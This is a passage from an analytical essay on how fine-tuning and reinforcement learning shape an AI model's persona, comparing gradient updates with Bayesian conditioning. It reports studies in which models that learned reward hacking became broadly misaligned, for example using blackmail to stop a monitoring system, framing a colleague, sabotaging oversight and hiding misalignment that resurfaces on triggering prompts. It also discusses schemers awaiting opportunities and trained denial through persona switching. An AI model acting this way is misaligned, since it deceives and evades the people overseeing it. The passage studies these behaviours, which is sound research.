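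By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack were hacking in nearly every attempt, and their misalignment had risen with it. The evaluations included one that gave a model a chance to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and another that gave it a chance to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a repaired version of the same problems did not become more misaligned. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to.

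Conditioning predicts this, since cheating is evidence of a dishonest character unless the rules permit it. But the evidence from other models is mixed. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute replicated some of the misalignment but found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Wang and colleagues found that hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment.

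Jose and Stastny then tried to change what hacking meant to the model before it learned to hack. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, that present hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet these models ended up more misaligned than models without the documents, even though learning to hack should not change the odds between good and bad characters if both now hack equally readily. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the five hacking runs without documents or inoculation.

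A different set of documents, which linked hacking to consequentialism (the view that only the results of an action matter morally), worked as intended. After the model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it gave consequentialist reasons significantly more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character, which pre-training presumably built from far more text.

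This failure matters for predicting training by conditioning, because the obvious way to estimate a likelihood ratio is to ask the model what sort of character would hack. Here the model's answers changed, but the effect of training didn't change accordingly. One can still defend conditioning by saying that the real likelihood ratio hadn't changed. Unless someone can measure that ratio before training, though, the defense only describes the result afterwards, so the triviality objection applies to characters as it does to parameters.

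### Pre-training on text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also change the prior. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the Assistant's values come from fragments of the many speakers in the training text. Much fiction about AI is about machines that turn on people, so adding text about well-behaved AI should raise the prior odds of a good Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of bad AI behavior to pre-training made the finished assistant worse, and adding descriptions of good behavior made it better.

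Whether the effect lasts is less clear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that add such documents between pre-training and post-training. In one, documents about an AI's principles improved its behavior in new situations, and the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. But Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear once post-training taught the model to reason, and that the documents gave no clear improvement on realistic tests. A competing explanation is that the documents mostly teach a model what to say in settings that resemble them.

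Fading effects don't refute conditioning, because a change in the prior can persist in the odds without being visible in a test. Suppose the documents make a good character ten times as probable relative to a bad one. If the odds after post-training would have been 1,000 to 1 without the documents, they are 10,000 to 1 with them, and the bad character's share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. A test with a few hundred conversations would not detect that difference. Jose and Stastny's result is harder to reconcile with conditioning, because their documents made the outcome worse.

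Stories in which an AI behaves well to the end are also consistent with the AI being a schemer that never saw a good opportunity, so they are evidence against scheming only if they include opportunities that a schemer would have taken.

### Why parameter updates don't follow Bayes' rule

A toy network shows how far gradient descent can depart from conditioning. Suppose the network has one adjustable score a_k for each character, and gives the character a weight w_k proportional to e raised to that score. If character k writes the text y with probability p_k(y), the network as a whole writes it with probability p(y) = Σ w_k p_k(y). The slope of the log-probability with respect to a score is

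$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a_k} = \frac{w_k\,p_k(y)}{p(y)} - w_k$$

The first term on the right is the character's posterior probability after seeing y, and w_k is its prior probability. A gradient step therefore moves each score in proportion to the difference between posterior and prior. For the insecure program, this difference is 0.835 − 0.01 = 0.825 for the careless character. With a step size of 0.1, the odds go from 1:99 to about 1:84, whereas Bayes' rule gives 5:1. Both move the odds in the same direction, but the distance a gradient step moves them depends on the step size, which has nothing to do with the evidence. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the difference is zero and neither the gradient step nor Bayes' rule changes the odds.

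The gap between Bayes' rule and the toy network widens with more examples. After 6,000 insecure programs, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 10^16,192 to 1 in favor of the careless character. The toy network reaches only about 1,200 to 1, because its updates shrink as the careless character becomes more probable. These shrinking updates make inoculation more robust than it would be under strict conditioning. If the careful character refused even one request for insecure code in a hundred, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favor of the careless character by about 10^26 over 6,000 examples, and inoculation would fail.

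With these invented probabilities, undoing the Bayesian update would take about 54,000 secure programs, and the toy network would need about 6,000 to return to even odds. But Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Recent examples evidently affect the model much more than earlier ones, whereas the result of conditioning doesn't depend on their order.

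That recovery may be less complete than it appears. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work in which later training on harmless data hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts resembling the original training data. A character who misbehaves only on such prompts fits both the original and the later data, so conditioning would favor it.

Real networks can also lower the loss by changing the characters' habits instead of the weight they give each character. If the characters' habits can vary in the toy network, the insecure program pushes the careful character toward writing insecure code, with a strength equal to that character's posterior probability times its chance of not writing such code, or about 0.165. A network that learned only in this way would write insecure code and remain careful about everything else. How much a network learns in each way depends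 on how it stores characters and habits, which the evidence ratio doesn't determine.

### What reinforcement learning can strengthen

In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose the output, so a single example can promote a character that the model almost never plays. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to produce the behavior. If it rewards insecure code, the average push on a character's score in the toy network is

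$$w_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where r_k is how often the character earns the reward and r̄ is the average over all characters. This equals r̄ times the push from a supervised example. The model writes insecure code in only 0.6% of its attempts at first, so the average push is 167 times weaker. In a batch of 64 attempts, there is a 68% chance that none earns the reward, and then the batch teaches the model nothing. If the careless character had a prior probability of one in a million and the careful one never wrote insecure code, the first reward would take two million attempts on average.

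The starting model should therefore matter more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues saw signs of this. They used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers from o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. This caused broad misalignment, and some of the written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona. The misalignment was substantially stronger in a version of the model without safety training, but safety training made no meaningful difference in the supervised experiments with GPT-4o.

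The training method can also stop updating the model while training still supplies evidence. Jose and Stastny's algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Once every attempt hacks successfully, all the scores are equal and the updates nearly vanish. In the runs with synthetic documents, the model's misalignment stayed flat from then until the end of training.

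Over a long training run, however, the range of behaviors the model samples can shift. Rewarding a slightly unusual behavior makes it common, and the model may then sometimes produce something more unusual. After many such steps, it may have dispositions that no character in the pre-training text had. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point slows this shift but doesn't rule it out.

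### Heavily reinforced models

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any characters to select from. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random parameters and reached superhuman play in chess and Go without human examples. They find mixed evidence on new learning in language models. In one 2025 study, models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pre-training data, but in another, small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

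They expect more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any persona. But developers already increased post-training substantially during 2025, and people who work with the models have the impression, though not a measurement, that the persona selection model didn't predict worse as a result. An online post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, accepts that supervised examples shift a model from rude characters toward helpful ones, but questions whether reinforcement learning works the same way.

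*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compared how Qwen3, Gemma 3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models respond to personas assigned in the prompt. Unlike Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had been trained with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Their performance varied less across personas than Llama's, but they followed the personas less faithfully. When asked to be a kindergartener, for example, a model might solve a math problem without sounding like a kindergartener.

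A posterior concentrated on one character would behave like this, because a short prompt would be too little evidence to shift it. A problem-solving skill that works independently of the character would produce the same behavior. The families also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

Other observations count against the strictest version of the view, which holds that a fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor of text with updated beliefs about the speaker. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether to give it a simple probability problem or ask it to plan a mass poisoning. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't writing as the Assistant. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The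 pre-trained model typically gave both outcomes about even odds across variants of this test. A pure predictor's coin flips shouldn't favor the Assistant's preferences unless the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues judge the strict version somewhat too strong.

Even if every sentence a model writes comes from a recognizable character, the choice between characters can serve a purpose that none of them has. In one example, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character called Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Someone who examined only the characters in this second case would find no dishonesty, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked.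 The behavioral selection model would treat the switching habit itself as a cognitive pattern that training rewards.
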